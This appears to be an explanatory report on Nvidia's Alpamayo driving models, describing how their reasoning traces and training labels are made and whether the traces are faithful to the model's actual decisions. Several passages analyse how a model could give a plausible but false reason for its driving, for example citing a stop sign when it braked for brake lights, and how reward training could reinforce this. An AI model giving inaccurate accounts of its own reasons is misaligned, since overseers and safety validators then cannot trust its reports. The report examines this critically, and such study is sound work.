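# Alpamayo's reasoning traces as explanations of self-driving decisions

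## What did Nvidia announce, and what does an Alpamayo explanation look like?

Alpamayo is Nvidia's family of neural networks for self-driving cars. From camera video, an Alpamayo model plans the car's path over the next few seconds and writes a sentence or two giving a reason for that path. Nvidia, best known for its AI chips, calls this text a reasoning trace. It launched the family on 5 January 2026 at CES, the electronics fair in Las Vegas. In the press release (Nvidia, 2026), its founder and chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that Alpamayo allows vehicles to "think through rare scenarios", drive safely in complicated surroundings and "explain their driving decisions". The last claim is separate from the claims about driving, since a car could drive well and explain its decisions badly, or the reverse.

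### Why a driving network would write sentences

Older self-driving software splits the job into modules. One finds the objects around the car, another predicts where they will go, and a third plans a route between them. Engineers design the interfaces between the modules by hand. End-to-end driving replaces the modules with a single network that learns the whole task. According to Axios' *ChatGPT moment for physical AI* (2026), Huang described Alpamayo on stage in Las Vegas as "trained end-to-end, literally from camera-in to actuation-out". This is slightly loose, because the network outputs a planned path, which a separate controller turns into steering and braking.

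End-to-end networks have a known weakness in the "long tail", the many situations that are each rare but that a car will eventually meet. Nvidia's technical post on the Alpamayo 2 Super model lists construction zones, partly hidden pedestrians, odd right-of-way encounters and objects entering the road. A network that learns by imitating recorded driving trains on few examples of each. End-to-end networks are also hard to inspect. An engineer can check whether a modular system's list of detected objects includes a pedestrian, but an end-to-end network doesn't have to produce such a list. Nvidia's developer page presents the traces as a way past this "black-box" planning.

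The remedy is chain of thought, a technique from language models. The model writes out intermediate steps before it gives its answer, which often improves the answer on hard problems. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), Nvidia's technical paper on the first model, applies the idea to a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes in images and text and produces text and physical actions. Here the action is a trajectory, the path the model plans for the next 6.4 seconds.

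Nvidia trains the models to do this in two ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from recorded scenes to reproduce the path the human driver took and a written reason, which came from annotators and other AI models rather than the drivers. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own traces and paths, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The scores in the paper reward a trace that another AI model grades highly, a path that matches the trace, and motion that is smooth, free of collisions and close to the human driver's.

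### What goes in and what comes out

Nvidia's *LLM Info* (2026), a fact sheet on the Alpamayo family, describes the inputs to Alpamayo 1, the first public model. The model takes video from four cameras, each supplying four frames that together cover the last 0.4 seconds. It also receives a record of the car's recent motion and, optionally, a command in words.

Alpamayo outputs the trace as ordinary text and the trajectory as 64 points at intervals of a tenth of a second. Each point gives a position relative to the car and the direction the car would be facing there. For a car moving at a steady 10 metres per second (36 km/h), the points are one metre apart and the last is 64 metres down the road. The network predicts an acceleration and a curvature for each of the 64 steps, and a simple model of vehicle motion then converts them into points. If the car is moving at 10 metres per second and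 the first acceleration is −1 metre per second squared, its speed a tenth of a second later is 9.9 metres per second. If the first curvature is 0.01 per metre, a bend with a radius of 100 metres, the car turns by a little over half a degree in that step. Nvidia's researchers chose this form because positions recorded by real cars are noisy, and because the resulting paths are ones a car can physically drive.

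Nvidia's developer tutorial uses a real clip of a car passing a construction zone, shown as sixteen images from four cameras at four moments. Alpamayo 1 can produce the trace "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction cones" for this clip, adding that the cones are "encroaching into the lane". The tutorial plots the trajectory generated with the trace next to the path the human driver actually followed.

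The sentence gives a manoeuvre, a direction, a purpose and a cause. The curve shows how far left the car will go, how soon, how fast, and where it will be after 6.4 seconds, but not the cones or the purpose. A reader can't work out the curve from the sentence, because Nvidia's list of manoeuvres distinguishes a nudge that stays inside the lane from one that briefly crosses the line, and "nudge to the left" could mean either.

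The example is also only one of several possible outputs. The models sample their output with some randomness, and a developer can change one setting in the tutorial's code to get several pairs of trace and path for the same sixteen images. A scene therefore has no single Alpamayo explanation, because each explanation accompanies a particular plan.

Other traces are longer. In an example from the *Alpamayo-R1* paper, the car approaches a junction where every driver must stop, and the model's trace begins "Ego is decelerating and stopping at the intersection due to the stop sign". ("Ego" is the engineers' word for the car itself.) The trace goes on to cite oncoming traffic, then a black SUV and a white pickup truck in the junction as the reason to yield, and it ends with the car accelerating straight ahead. In the accompanying plan, the car gives way to the vehicles that entered before it.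 The researchers timed the model using a trace of 40 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), so these traces are short compared with the pages of reasoning some chatbots produce.

The traces are deliberately short. In Nvidia's format, called Chain of Causation, a trace should contain one driving decision from a fixed list of manoeuvres, such as yielding or changing lane, and only the observed factors said to have caused it. Remarks about sunny weather or the need for caution do not belong.

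Nvidia's August 2026 announcement lists five outputs for the largest model, Alpamayo 2 Super: a trajectory, a reasoning trace, answers to questions about the scene with boxes drawn around the objects it refers to, Chain of Causation labels for other people's driving clips, and a "meta-action" such as yield, stop or change lane. The *Alpamayo-R1* paper uses "meta-action" for something much smaller, a simple motion such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left" that a fixed rule can identify from a trajectory. A single lane change to the left may consist of steering left, steering briefly right to straighten up, and going straight.

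### Plausible, faithful and functional

Whether a sentence like the one about the cones is a good explanation depends on what you want from it. This is easier to see with a human driver.

Suppose a woman driving with a friend slows before a pedestrian crossing. He asks why, and she says there was a child at the kerb. He saw the child too, and the answer satisfies him. Her explanation is *plausible*, meaning it seems right to the person who hears it. Plausibility depends on what the listener can see and what he already believes about driving.

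Now suppose she hadn't noticed the child when she braked. The car in front had braked, and she did the same without thinking. A moment later she saw the child, and when her friend asked why she had braked, that was the reason that came to mind. She isn't lying, and she may well believe what she says, but her explanation is not *faithful*, because a faithful explanation reflects the process that produced the decision. Her friend can't tell from her answer, which would be the same word for word in either case. The difference is that here she would have slowed down even if the child hadn't been there, because the car in front braked.

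An explanation can also be faithful but hard to believe. If she had slowed because she mistook a litter bin for a dog, and said so, her friend might think she was joking.

*Functional* reasoning is reasoning that improves performance. Some driving instructors ask learners to talk aloud as they drive. If a learner brakes sooner when she mutters "child at the kerb, might step out" than when she is silent, the muttering is functional. But it may not be faithful. Talking might help only because it keeps her eyes on the pavement. In that case, listing shop names could help nearly as much, and a listener would learn little about why she braked from her words about the child. The opposite case is more common. A driver who truthfully explains her decision after stopping the car gives a faithful account, but it did not improve her driving.

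Nvidia's researchers write in *Alpamayo-R1* that reasoning in their model should be "a functional component that improves both training efficiency and closed-loop driving performance". In closed-loop tests, the model steers a simulated car and its actions affect what happens next. Comparing driving with and without traces can provide good evidence that the traces help, even if it doesn't settle whether any given trace states the real reason for a decision.

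Reasoning-action consistency differs from these properties, although the paper sometimes uses the word "faithfully" to describe it. It is the agreement between the manoeuvre a trace describes and the trajectory planned with it, which the researchers check by comparing the two. The woman in the example would pass such a check because she says she slowed, and she did. The check does not test the part of her sentence about the child.

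### The models and their names

Nvidia has released four main models in the family within a year and has renamed some of them. The model in the 2025 paper was Alpamayo-R1. Nvidia renamed it Alpamayo 1 at CES and was calling it Alpamayo 1 Nano by August 2026, though the download page and the paper keep the original name. Most dates and sizes in the table come from the fact sheet. Those for Alpamayo 1.5 come from the model's catalogue entry, Nvidia's *Alpamayo-1.5-10B* (2026), and those for Alpamayo 2 Edge come from Nvidia's *Running AV Reasoning Models Within Onboard Compute and Latency Limits* (2026). Size means the number of parameters, the values a network learns. Each model combines a large "backbone", which interprets the video and writes the text, with a smaller "action expert", which produces the path.

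| Model | Released | Size | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1 (Alpamayo-R1, later 1 Nano) | 5 January 2026 | 10 billion (8 + 2) | Trace and path from four cameras |
| Alpamayo 1.5 (later 1.5 Nano) | 19 March 2026 | 10 billion (8.2 + 2.3) | Navigation instructions, questions from users, varying numbers of cameras |
| Alpamayo 2 Super | Announced 31 May 2026, weights released 4 August 2026 | 34 billion (32 + 2.3) | View all round the car, meta-actions, boxes around objects, automatic labelling |
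| Alpamayo 2 Edge | 10 November 2026 | Backbone of 2 billion, plus action expert | Small enough to run in the car; writes a trace only when needed |

Some sources list Alpamayo 2 Super at 32 billion parameters, which counts only the backbone. That was the figure at the launch in May, for instance in Nvidia's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* (2026). Nvidia publishes the weights (the learned parameters) for the whole Alpamayo family, so outside researchers can run and test the models. By August 2026, people had downloaded the weights more than 600,000 times.

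Results in the paper may not apply to Alpamayo 1, the model Nvidia released for download, because many of the experiments used much smaller versions. The reinforcement-learning results, for example, come from a model with half a billion parameters, a twentieth of the size of Alpamayo 1.

Until November, Nvidia did not intend the Alpamayo models to drive cars directly. It presented the larger models as teachers that carmakers would use to train smaller ones for their vehicles. Alpamayo 2 Edge is meant to drive cars directly, and in December Nvidia (2026) added a variant of it that steers humanoid and other mobile robots.

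### What Nvidia says the traces are for

In the post that launched Alpamayo 1, Nvidia wrote that the traces "expose the logic behind each decision", which amounts to claiming that they are faithful. In its technical post on Alpamayo 2 Super, Nvidia made a weaker claim, that the trace provides "insights into why a driving decision was made". The company makes three practical claims on the basis of these descriptions.

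One claim is that the traces help with safety validation, the work of gathering evidence that a car is safe enough before it carries people. The fact sheet describes Alpamayo's decisions as "inspectable and auditable for safety validation". In the August announcement, Nvidia wrote that the traces "integrate with NVIDIA Halos safety-validation workflows" (Halos is its safety system for automated vehicles) and support work towards ISO/PAS 8800, an international specification for the safety of AI in road vehicles. The 2025 paper suggests that reasoning in text could also allow "runtime safety cross-checks and monitoring" in cars already on the road.

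Nvidia also claims that the traces help with debugging. According to the post on Alpamayo 2 Super, having both a path and a trace makes it easier to "diagnose whether a failure originated in perception, reasoning, or action generation". If the car in the construction zone had driven into the cones and the trace didn't mention them, an engineer would suspect that the model never registered them. If the trace mentioned the cones but ended with a decision to stay on course, the engineer would suspect the reasoning. If the trace called for a nudge to the left but the path went straight, the engineer would suspect the step that generates the path. Each fault needs a different repair, so a trace that distinguished them would save a lot of work.

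Nvidia's remaining claim is about trust. Its January press release calls explainability, along with better driving, "critical to scaling trust and safety in intelligent vehicles". When Nvidia announced Alpamayo 2 Super, Huang spoke of systems that "explain decisions, earn trust and scale safely", as quoted in GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Alpamayo 2 Super AI model for safer robotaxis*. Nvidia does not always specify whose trust it means. The August announcement refers to decisions that developers can "inspect, validate and trust". The fact sheet also mentions passengers, listing among Alpamayo's uses a car that speaks its reasoning aloud and answers their questions.

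## Where do the reasons in the training data come from?

Nvidia taught Alpamayo to write reasons for its driving by training it on the Chain of Causation dataset, which contains hundreds of thousands of reasons for other people's driving. Annotators and AI models wrote these reasons from recordings.

### Three faults in earlier datasets

Researchers had collected explanations of driving before Alpamayo. BDD-X, a dataset from 2018, contains a small number that people wrote by hand, and later projects used language models to produce more. Nvidia's *Alpamayo-R1* describes three faults in these explanations.

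Many of the explanations are vague about what the car should do. One describes a person pushing a trolley towards the car along the left side of the road, and ends with "Please be cautious." A cautious driver might slow down, move to the right, or only watch the trolley. The advice fits all three, so a model learns very little from it about which path goes with which words.

Other explanations are superficial. An account of a car travelling fast on a highway includes the remarks that there is no traffic light, that there seem to be no pedestrians and that "It is sunny." These remarks would have been just as true if the driver had braked, so they can't explain why she didn't.

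The remaining fault comes from hindsight. Labellers often watched the whole clip before writing, and some cited causes that the driver could not yet have seen. Suppose a car begins to slow near a junction, and three seconds later a cyclist comes out from behind a parked van. A labeller who knows how the clip ends may write that the car slowed for the cyclist. Training on this label pairs images that show no cyclist with a sentence that mentions one, which is likely to teach the model to report cyclists that aren't there.

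### From a clip to a sentence

Nvidia's own procedure has five steps, and most of its rules are there to keep these faults out.

The researchers first use software rules to select raw recordings, each 20 seconds long, that contain a clear decision in one of sixteen kinds of scenario. They balance the number of clips of each kind. In eleven of the sixteen, the driver reacts at once to something such as a red light, a speed bump or a car cutting in. In the other five, the driver is considering a manoeuvre or watching for a reason to make one, such as when waiting for a gap before changing lane or watching pedestrians who look as if they might cross but don't.

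The next step is to place the keyframe, the moment treated as the point of decision. In most reactive scenarios, it falls half a second before the car's motion changes. For traffic lights, it is either half a second before the braking starts or the moment the light turns yellow or red, whichever is later. Otherwise, if a driver was already slowing when the light changed, the keyframe could fall while the light was still green, and the label would again cite an event that hadn't happened yet. For scenarios in which the driver is preparing or waiting, annotators mark a stretch of time and Nvidia samples keyframes from it.

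Half a second is a convention and doesn't measure when the driver decided. If she takes a full second to move her foot after seeing a hazard, anything that first appears in the half-second before the keyframe is inside the labeller's window but came too late to affect that movement.

The labeller then lists possible causes, using only the two seconds before the keyframe. The list is open-ended and can include other road users, traffic lights, signs, road features, lane markings, the car's required route, and conditions such as roadworks or bad weather. The labeller can list weather only if it affected the decision.

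In the fourth step, the labeller chooses the decision from a fixed list. They pick at most one decision about speed and at most one about steering, in each case the first that the car carries out after the keyframe. They can also choose "None".

| | Decision | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Set speed tracking | Holds or reaches a target speed with nothing in the way |
| | Lead obstacle following | Keeps a safe gap to the vehicle ahead |
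| | Speed adaptation | Adjusts to a bend, slope, bump, ramp or turn |
| | Gap-searching | Adjusts speed to find or open a gap before moving across |
| | Acceleration for passing | Speeds up to overtake a slower vehicle |
| | Yield | Slows or stops to give way to particular road users |
| | Stop for static constraints | Slows to a fixed point, such as a stop line or red light, and waits |
| Steering | Lane keeping and centring | Stays between the lines |
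| | Merge or split | Moves from one road to another, as from a slip road to a motorway |
| | In-lane nudge | Shifts within the lane to give an obstacle more room |
| | Out-of-lane nudge | Briefly crosses the line for the same purpose, then returns |
| | Lane change | Moves fully into the next lane |
| | Pull-over | Moves to the kerb, the shoulder or a stopping place |
| | Turn | Takes a different road, or makes a U-turn |
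| | Manoeuvre abort | Gives up a steering manoeuvre and returns to the centre of the lane |

Last, the labeller writes the sentence, using a small set of verbs that match the decisions and citing only the causes from the earlier list that led to the decision. The labeller can't write "be cautious", because caution isn't on the list.

### Human and automatic labelling

Human annotators label each eight-second sample in two stages, using a tool that separates the first two seconds from the last six. They first record causes from the two seconds of history, then use all eight seconds to choose the decisions and write the trace. They also discard clips in which the driver did something illegal or unsafe. This is sensible if the aim is to teach good driving, but it leaves the model with few or no examples of explanations such as "braked late because the driver missed the sign".

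According to *Alpamayo-R1*, the tool shows annotators video, plots of the car's speed and steering, an overhead view with the lanes drawn in, and boxes around obstacles. The public Alpamayo 1 works from camera images that cover only the last 0.4 seconds. An annotator can therefore cite a pedestrian who disappeared behind a van a second before the keyframe. That label is correct, but the model can only learn to guess it, because the pedestrian appears in none of the frames it receives.

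A second annotator checks every label, and experienced auditors check 10 to 20 per cent again, chosen according to how well each annotator performs. The checkers follow four rules. Every decision needs at least one recorded cause, or a note that the cause was not observed. The cause must explain the decision without being circular. If the decision did not change, the label should be "None". Annotators should prefer the immediate cause to background conditions. For example, if a car stops behind another car at a red light, the label should name the car in front.

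The last rule makes labels consistent, but it picks one cause by convention when the recording doesn't show which one the driver responded to. The driver behind the stopped car might have been watching the light all along, and would have stopped for it on an empty road. Either cause was enough to make the driver stop, and the label includes only the one the rule selects. A model trained on many such labels will learn the rule.

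People check only about a tenth of the data. For the rest, Nvidia's software first identifies simple motions such as "gentle decelerate" from the recorded path, ten times a second, and sets keyframes where one motion changes to another. A large vision-language model such as OpenAI's GPT-5 then writes the label. It receives the video at two frames a second, along with the car's path, speed and simple motions, for the future as well as the past.

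When a car comes up behind a slow van, the first two seconds may be equally consistent with following it and with overtaking it, so without the later footage the labelling model would have to guess which the driver chose. The prompt therefore tells the model to look for causes in the first two seconds and use the next six to determine which decision the driver made. The model ranks the causes and keeps those that directly influenced the decision.

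This deals with the cyclist behind the van, provided the model follows the prompt, but some hindsight remains. The labeller, whether human or machine, already knows what the driver did and chooses which causes to keep with that knowledge. If the car overtook the van, the labeller cites the van's low speed, and if it stayed behind, the labeller cites the oncoming traffic. But Alpamayo has to write its trace without knowing what the human driver did next.

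### One clip from start to finish

The paper also includes a reference label for the all-way stop described earlier, where Alpamayo's trace cited a black SUV and a white pickup truck. The timings here are invented because the paper doesn't give them.

Suppose the driver starts to brake 9 seconds into the recording. Under the selection rules, the clip counts as stopping for a light or sign, and the keyframe goes at 8.5 seconds. An annotator watches from 6.5 to 8.5 seconds and notes an all-way stop sign, a black SUV on the left and a white car on the right. She then watches up to 14.5 seconds. The car slows, stops and waits, which is legal, so the clip is kept. She chooses "stop for static constraints" for speed and lane keeping for steering.

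In the automatic version, a detector finds the change from "maintain speed" to "gentle decelerate" and uses it to set the keyframe. GPT-5 gets video from about sixteen moments, four before the keyframe and twelve after it, along with a path that ends in a stop. It should produce much the same list of causes and the same decision.

The actual label in *Alpamayo-R1* describes the car as "decelerating and waiting at the stop sign" because the intersection is an all-way stop. It adds that the SUV and the white car are both going straight, and ends with "Ego will likely proceed after yielding to these vehicles." This is looser than the format allows, because stopping at a sign and yielding to other drivers are separate entries on the list, and the last sentence is a forecast. The driver stopped because of the sign, and the other vehicles only explain why she hasn't set off again.

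If the driver took this road every day, braked at the same tree out of habit, and noticed the SUV only after stopping, the recording and the label would not change.

### How good are the labels?

Nvidia's researchers used GPT-5 to evaluate the labels on 2,000 samples from across the scenarios. Language models are unreliable when they grade free text, so the researchers had GPT-5 answer true-or-false questions about the driving decision, the presence of the causal factors, and whether the stated cause could produce the stated effect. When people evaluated the same automatic labels, their verdicts matched GPT-5's 92 per cent of the time. By this measure, the structured traces scored 132.8 per cent higher on causal relationships than free-form traces, which don't have to name a decision or its causes.

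The 92 per cent is the judge's score, not the share of labels that are right. How good that score is depends on how often the correct answer was "true", which the paper doesn't report. If it was "true" nine times in ten, a judge that always answered "true" would score 90 per cent.

The 132.8 per cent gain means that the structured traces scored about 2.3 times as high as the free-form ones. The scores could be 93 against 40 or 47 against 20, which would describe very different datasets. Some of the gain comes from the choice of questions, which ask about decisions and causal factors that only the structured format requires the writer to state. GPT-5 may also have been marking its own work, since the researchers name it as a labeller too, but the agreement with human evaluators makes this less serious.

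Still, the labels are plausibly much better than "Please be cautious." The researchers don't claim they are perfect. They doubt that full agreement is a well-defined target, because causes are so ambiguous in complicated traffic. Their main defense of the automatic labels is that models trained on them drive better.

Alpamayo 2 Super can now write labels. Nvidia reports that the model's output scored 0.652 for similarity to expert annotations on 8,000 internal clips, compared with 0.450 for Qwen3-VL 32B, a general-purpose model from Alibaba. An internal judge model assigned the scores. Nvidia's post gives the same two figures for a separate test of question answering, so one pair may be a copying error.

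### From 700,000 traces to 3.7 million

The paper describes 700,000 labelled video segments, and the model's download page, Nvidia's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), gives the same number. Nvidia lists 3 million traces for Alpamayo 1.5, and Nvidia's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026) lists roughly 3.7 million. (The August fact sheet gives 3 million for Alpamayo 1 as well, which conflicts with that model's own page.)

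The amount of video grew far more slowly. Nvidia reports 80,000 hours each for Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, and about 115,000 for Alpamayo 2 Super. The number of traces per hour of driving therefore rose from about 9 for Alpamayo 1 to about 37 for 1.5. Automatic labelling probably accounts for most of this increase, since the two releases were only a few months apart. The download pages mention both human and automated labelling but don't give the proportions. If people still verified a tenth of the data for Alpamayo 2 Super, they would have had to check about 370,000 traces.

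Outsiders can inspect very little of this because the training data is private. Nvidia's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (March 2026) announced "manually verified" labels for part of its public driving dataset. In August, Nvidia counted 1,728 of them on 1,450 training clips and 349 on 290 validation clips, or about one public label for every 1,800 used to train Alpamayo 2 Super. "Verified" means that a person approved the label, but either a person or a model could have drafted it. The clips also come from a collection of rare and difficult scenes, so an error rate measured on them would not apply to the millions of private labels. Nvidia has also released its automatic labelling software, so other researchers can repeat the method on their own recordings with a labelling model of their choice.

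Another set of labels is hidden for a public competition, the *Physical AI AV Reasoning Challenge* (2026), which Nvidia runs with Texas A&M University. Entrants submit explanations for 260 events in 199 clips, and a judge model estimates how well each explanation matches the hidden label. In October Nvidia withdrew 15 other clips from the test because human annotations of them had appeared in another of its datasets.

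Nvidia's *CASCADE* dataset contains 2,066 clips that people labelled without automatic help, with one annotator and one independent reviewer for each clip. It records causes as links instead of sentences. A "because of" link might connect the car's braking to a yellow light, while an "influenced by" link covers things that affected a road user's behaviour without directly causing it. This allows finer distinctions than a single sentence with one preferred cause. The annotators apply the same links to other drivers and pedestrians, whose behaviour they likewise judge from the outside.

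### Reasons an observer would accept

Nvidia's labellers infer a driver's reasons from the scene, like the passenger in the earlier example who sees a child at the kerb and accepts the child as the reason for braking. They are better equipped than he is, because they know the rules of the road, can replay the scene, and have a colleague check their work. They produce a careful account of why a driver would sensibly have done what this driver did. In most cases that is probably also why she did it, since people generally stop at stop signs because of the sign, but the procedure can't detect the cases where her reason was different.

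Alpamayo is one step further away. Supervised fine-tuning trains it to imitate the labeller's trace as well as the driver's path. The loss in *Alpamayo-R1*, the quantity that training reduces, splits into two terms:

loss = −log P(trace | scene) − log P(path | scene, trace)

The first term is small when the model gives high probability to the labeller's words. If the trace so far is "stopping due to the stop" and the model gives "sign" a probability of 0.9, that word adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.1, it adds 2.3. The second term does the same for the path. Neither term measures what in the images led the model to its path. A model could brake entirely because of the brake lights of the car ahead and still name the stop sign as its reason. The loss would still be low if its sentence matched the labeller's and its path matched the recording.

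So imitation teaches the model to give the reasons an observer would accept for the driving in the recording. These could also be the reasons for the model's own driving. Stop signs help predict both what drivers do and what labellers write, and a network trained to predict both might well use the same internal signal for each. The model also produces the trace before the path, so the path can depend on it. But the labels don't require either, and Nvidia's researchers warn that a model at this stage may memorise common patterns of reasoning or cite causes that aren't in the scene. The reinforcement learning that follows grades traces against the same kind of label.

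A model can be good at explaining what a car should do, and why, without planning a path. Nvidia's reasoning benchmark for rare scenes tests this kind of explanation, and Nvidia lists Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433 and GPT-5.5, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, at 0.502. A high score is evidence that a model understands traffic, but not that it can report on its own decisions.

In its labelling mode, Alpamayo 2 Super by default receives the path that a car went on to take and explains it. For clips with no recorded future, Nvidia's sample code has the model plan its own path, then feeds that path back to it as the "observed" motion, without the trace the model wrote while planning. The model therefore explains its own plan the same way it would explain another driver's path. Even if this explanation agreed with the planning trace, that wouldn't show that either was faithful, because the model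 learned to write both from observers' accounts.

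## How is the written reason connected to the planned path?

An Alpamayo model writes its reasoning trace before it plans the path. Nvidia's researchers set out the full order in *Alpamayo-R1* as a sequence:

[images, past motion, reason, path]

Each part of the sequence can depend on everything before it, so the path can depend on the images, the motion and the reason. The order alone doesn't show whether the path actually depends on the reason.

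### From the cameras to the sentence

Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation*, worked through the 3,462 lines of code that Nvidia released for running Alpamayo 1. The model cuts each of its sixteen images into small patches, and a vision encoder turns the patches into tokens, which here are lists of numbers rather than pieces of words. In the example in Nvidia's paper, an image of 448 by 280 pixels becomes 160 tokens, so sixteen images become 2,560. The model also receives the past motion as 16 positions from the last 1.6 seconds, four times the period the images cover, and a short written instruction to produce the reasoning and then the trajectory.

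All of this goes to the backbone, a language model with 36 layers. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, called a key and a value. Roughly, the key determines which later tokens will draw on this one, and the value is what they get from it. In an operation called attention, the layer compares a new token with the earlier keys, turns the matches into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The model stores the keys and values in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token.

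The backbone then writes the trace one token at a time. Suppose that for the construction clip it has written "Nudge to the left to increase clearance from the construction". It chooses the next word using the cached images, the cached motion and the words so far. If that word is "cones", the model adds a key and a value for it to the cache in every layer. Information only flows forwards, so the words the model writes don't change the cached images.

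When the model finishes writing the trace, its cache covers the images, the past motion and the trace itself. The model passes this whole cache to the action expert, the smaller network that plans the path. Jeon and colleagues point out that there is no separate interface between reasoning and planning. No component extracts the decision "nudge left" from the trace and sends it to the action expert as a command.

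### From random numbers to a path

In training, the backbone writes the path itself. The researchers round each acceleration and curvature to one of a fixed set of values, which turns the 64 steps into 128 tokens that the backbone can learn to predict like words. This method is too slow for a moving car. In the researchers' timing, it took 222 milliseconds, while the action expert took 8.75 milliseconds.

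The action expert uses flow matching, a method that begins with random numbers and adjusts them in small steps until they form a plan. The update is:

new draft = old draft + 0.1 × v(old draft, scene, reason)

The draft is the full list of accelerations and curvatures, "scene" stands for the images and past motion, and v is the network's estimate of which direction the draft should move. By default, the model repeats the update ten times.

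To train v, the researchers mix the plan *a* from a recorded drive with random noise *ε* to make a draft, *ta* + (1 − *t*)*ε*, where *t* runs from 0 to 1. The correct direction from the noise to the plan is *a* − *ε*. Suppose the driver's acceleration at one step was −1.0 and the noise is 0.6. Halfway through, the draft is −0.2, and the network should output −1.6. When the model plans for itself, it has no recorded plan, so it starts from noise, say 0.6. If it estimates the direction as −1.6 every time, ten changes of −0.16 take it to −1.0. The model adjusts all 128 numbers together and makes a new estimate at each step.

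Random starting points are useful because a scene often allows several good plans. A driver behind a parked van might wait or go round it, and a network trained to output a single average plan could produce one between the two, which might clip the van. With flow matching, different starting points can lead to different complete plans.

### Two routes to the path

In the formula, v depends on both the scene and the reason. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) describes the connection in more detail: each layer of the action expert attends to its own draft and to the full cache of the matching backbone layer. The action expert can therefore draw on the images and past motion directly, as well as on the trace. This gives two routes:

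scene → reason → path

scene → path

On the longer route, the backbone would detect the cones in the construction clip and write "nudge to the left", and the action expert would turn those words into a curve to the left. On the shorter route, the action expert would detect the cones in the stored images and plan the same curve whatever the sentence said. Someone reading the output would see the same sentence and the same curve either way. Both routes can also contribute at once, in any proportion.

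The model learns P(path | scene, reason), the probability of each path given the scene and the reason. The design doesn't prevent this from equaling P(path | scene), in which case the reason has no effect on the path. This would happen if the action expert gave almost no weight to the trace's entries in the cache.

Nvidia couldn't simply remove the shorter route. The sentence doesn't include the distance to the cones or how far they stick out, and the action expert needs both, along with the car's speed, to place 64 points on the road. But because the shorter route exists, the trace's influence on the path has to be measured. *Alpamayo-R1* says that the decisions in the traces should "directly condition or control" the path. The path is conditioned on the trace because the action expert has access to it. The trace controls the path only if a different decision in the trace would produce a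 different path, which the architecture doesn't guarantee.

In many scenes, training does little to make the action expert use the trace. If the light is red and the car in front has stopped, the images are enough to predict that the driver will stop, and reading "stop for the lead vehicle" adds almost nothing. The trace helps more when the scene leaves the decision open, as with the driver behind the slow van, who might follow or overtake. The label reveals which she did, so an action expert that reads it can predict her path much better than one that only has the images. This hindsight in the labels is a problem for explanation, but here it probably strengthens the link between trace and path. However, the labelled examples almost never pair a scene with a trace that contradicts it, so the action expert gets little training in how to handle a conflict between them.

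The cache entry for "cones" contains more than the word, because the backbone computed it while attending to the images, and it may include where the cones are. The action expert could use that entry to locate the cones without using the sentence's recommendation about them. The path would then depend on the trace's part of the cache but not on the trace's meaning.

Researchers can change the text while leaving the visual features as they were. *VLADriveBench* (2026), a benchmark for driving models, does this by replacing Alpamayo's trace with other words and recomputing the cache. Putting the model's own trace back in this way produced an identical cache and path, so the procedure itself doesn't disturb the plan. In some other driving models, the text is less directly connected to the planner. The planner in ORION, for example, reads a special planning token instead of the written text,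 according to Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*.

Jeon and colleagues found an early hint about how much the trace affects the path in Alpamayo 1. When a developer asks for six paths, the model normally writes six traces, one for each. When the researchers changed the program so that all the paths shared one trace, the variety of paths did not fall by a meaningful amount. Most of the variety therefore seems to come from the random starting numbers. This evidence is limited, because the six traces for a scene may all have recommended much the same thing, such as a nudge to the left. In that case, sharing one trace would change very little even in a model that followed its traces closely.

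### What imitation leaves undone

Nvidia's researchers give four reasons why supervised fine-tuning isn't enough.

The automatic labels contain mistakes about causes, and the model can learn the mistakes along with the rest. It may also memorise common patterns of reasoning that fail at an unfamiliar junction. It can invent causes too, because predicting the labeller's next word doesn't require checking that word against the images. A model can mention a pedestrian just because pedestrians often come up in sentences like the one it is writing. (The two examples that the paper illustrates are closer to omissions. In one, the model describes an uneventful drive behind a red car and leaves out the construction barriers ahead.)

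The trace and the path can contradict each other because imitation training includes no check that they agree. In one of the paper's examples, the trace describes stopping at a stop sign and then accelerating, but the planned path stops partway and never resumes. In another, the trace describes following the car ahead, but the path drifts into a different lane.

These problems are worse in use than in training. During fine-tuning, the model always continues from the labeller's words, even if it would have chosen different ones. On the road, it has to continue from its own words, including any early mistakes.

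### What the three rewards check

During reinforcement learning, the model makes a group of attempts at each scene, each with a trace and a path, and the training program scores them. Attempts that score above the group's average get more weight. For example, if two attempts score 3 and 1, their average is 2, and the simplest setting of the researchers' formula gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Training then raises the probability of the better attempt far more than that of the worse one. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from its fine-tuned version. Because this training takes a lot of computation, the researchers concentrated on scenes where the probabilities the model gave its attempts disagreed with the scores, and mixed in a similar number of random scenes.

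One of the score's three parts is a reasoning reward. A large reasoning model, such as DeepSeek-R1 or Nvidia's Cosmos-Reason, receives the most recent camera images, the labelled trace and the new trace, and grades how well the new trace agrees with the label from 0 to 5. A 5 means that the behaviour and causes are fully consistent with the label. A 3 means that the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 means that the trace is unrelated to the label or the opposite of it.

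This should reduce invented causes and omissions like the one in the barriers example, since the label would usually mention the barriers. But the critic has no information about how the model chose its path. In the earlier example, the model brakes because of the brake lights ahead, but the label names the stop sign. A trace that mentions the brake lights might score 3, and one that mentions the sign would score 5, so training would push the model towards citing the sign, which is a plausible reason for braking but not the model's actual one.

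The consistency reward compares the trace with the path. A program converts the path into meta-actions for speed and steering, works out from the trace what the car is supposed to do, and checks by rule whether the two match. The score is 1 if both speed and steering agree and 0 otherwise, including when the trace contains no recognisable driving decision.

As an example, take a car travelling straight at 10 metres per second. Its planned path slows by 2 metres per second every second, so it stops after 5 seconds and 25 metres. The meta-actions are to decelerate, stop and go straight. The light is red and nobody is crossing. The paper doesn't list its matching rules, but by its description four possible traces would score as follows:

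| Trace | Score | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Stop for the red light" | 1 | The path stops |
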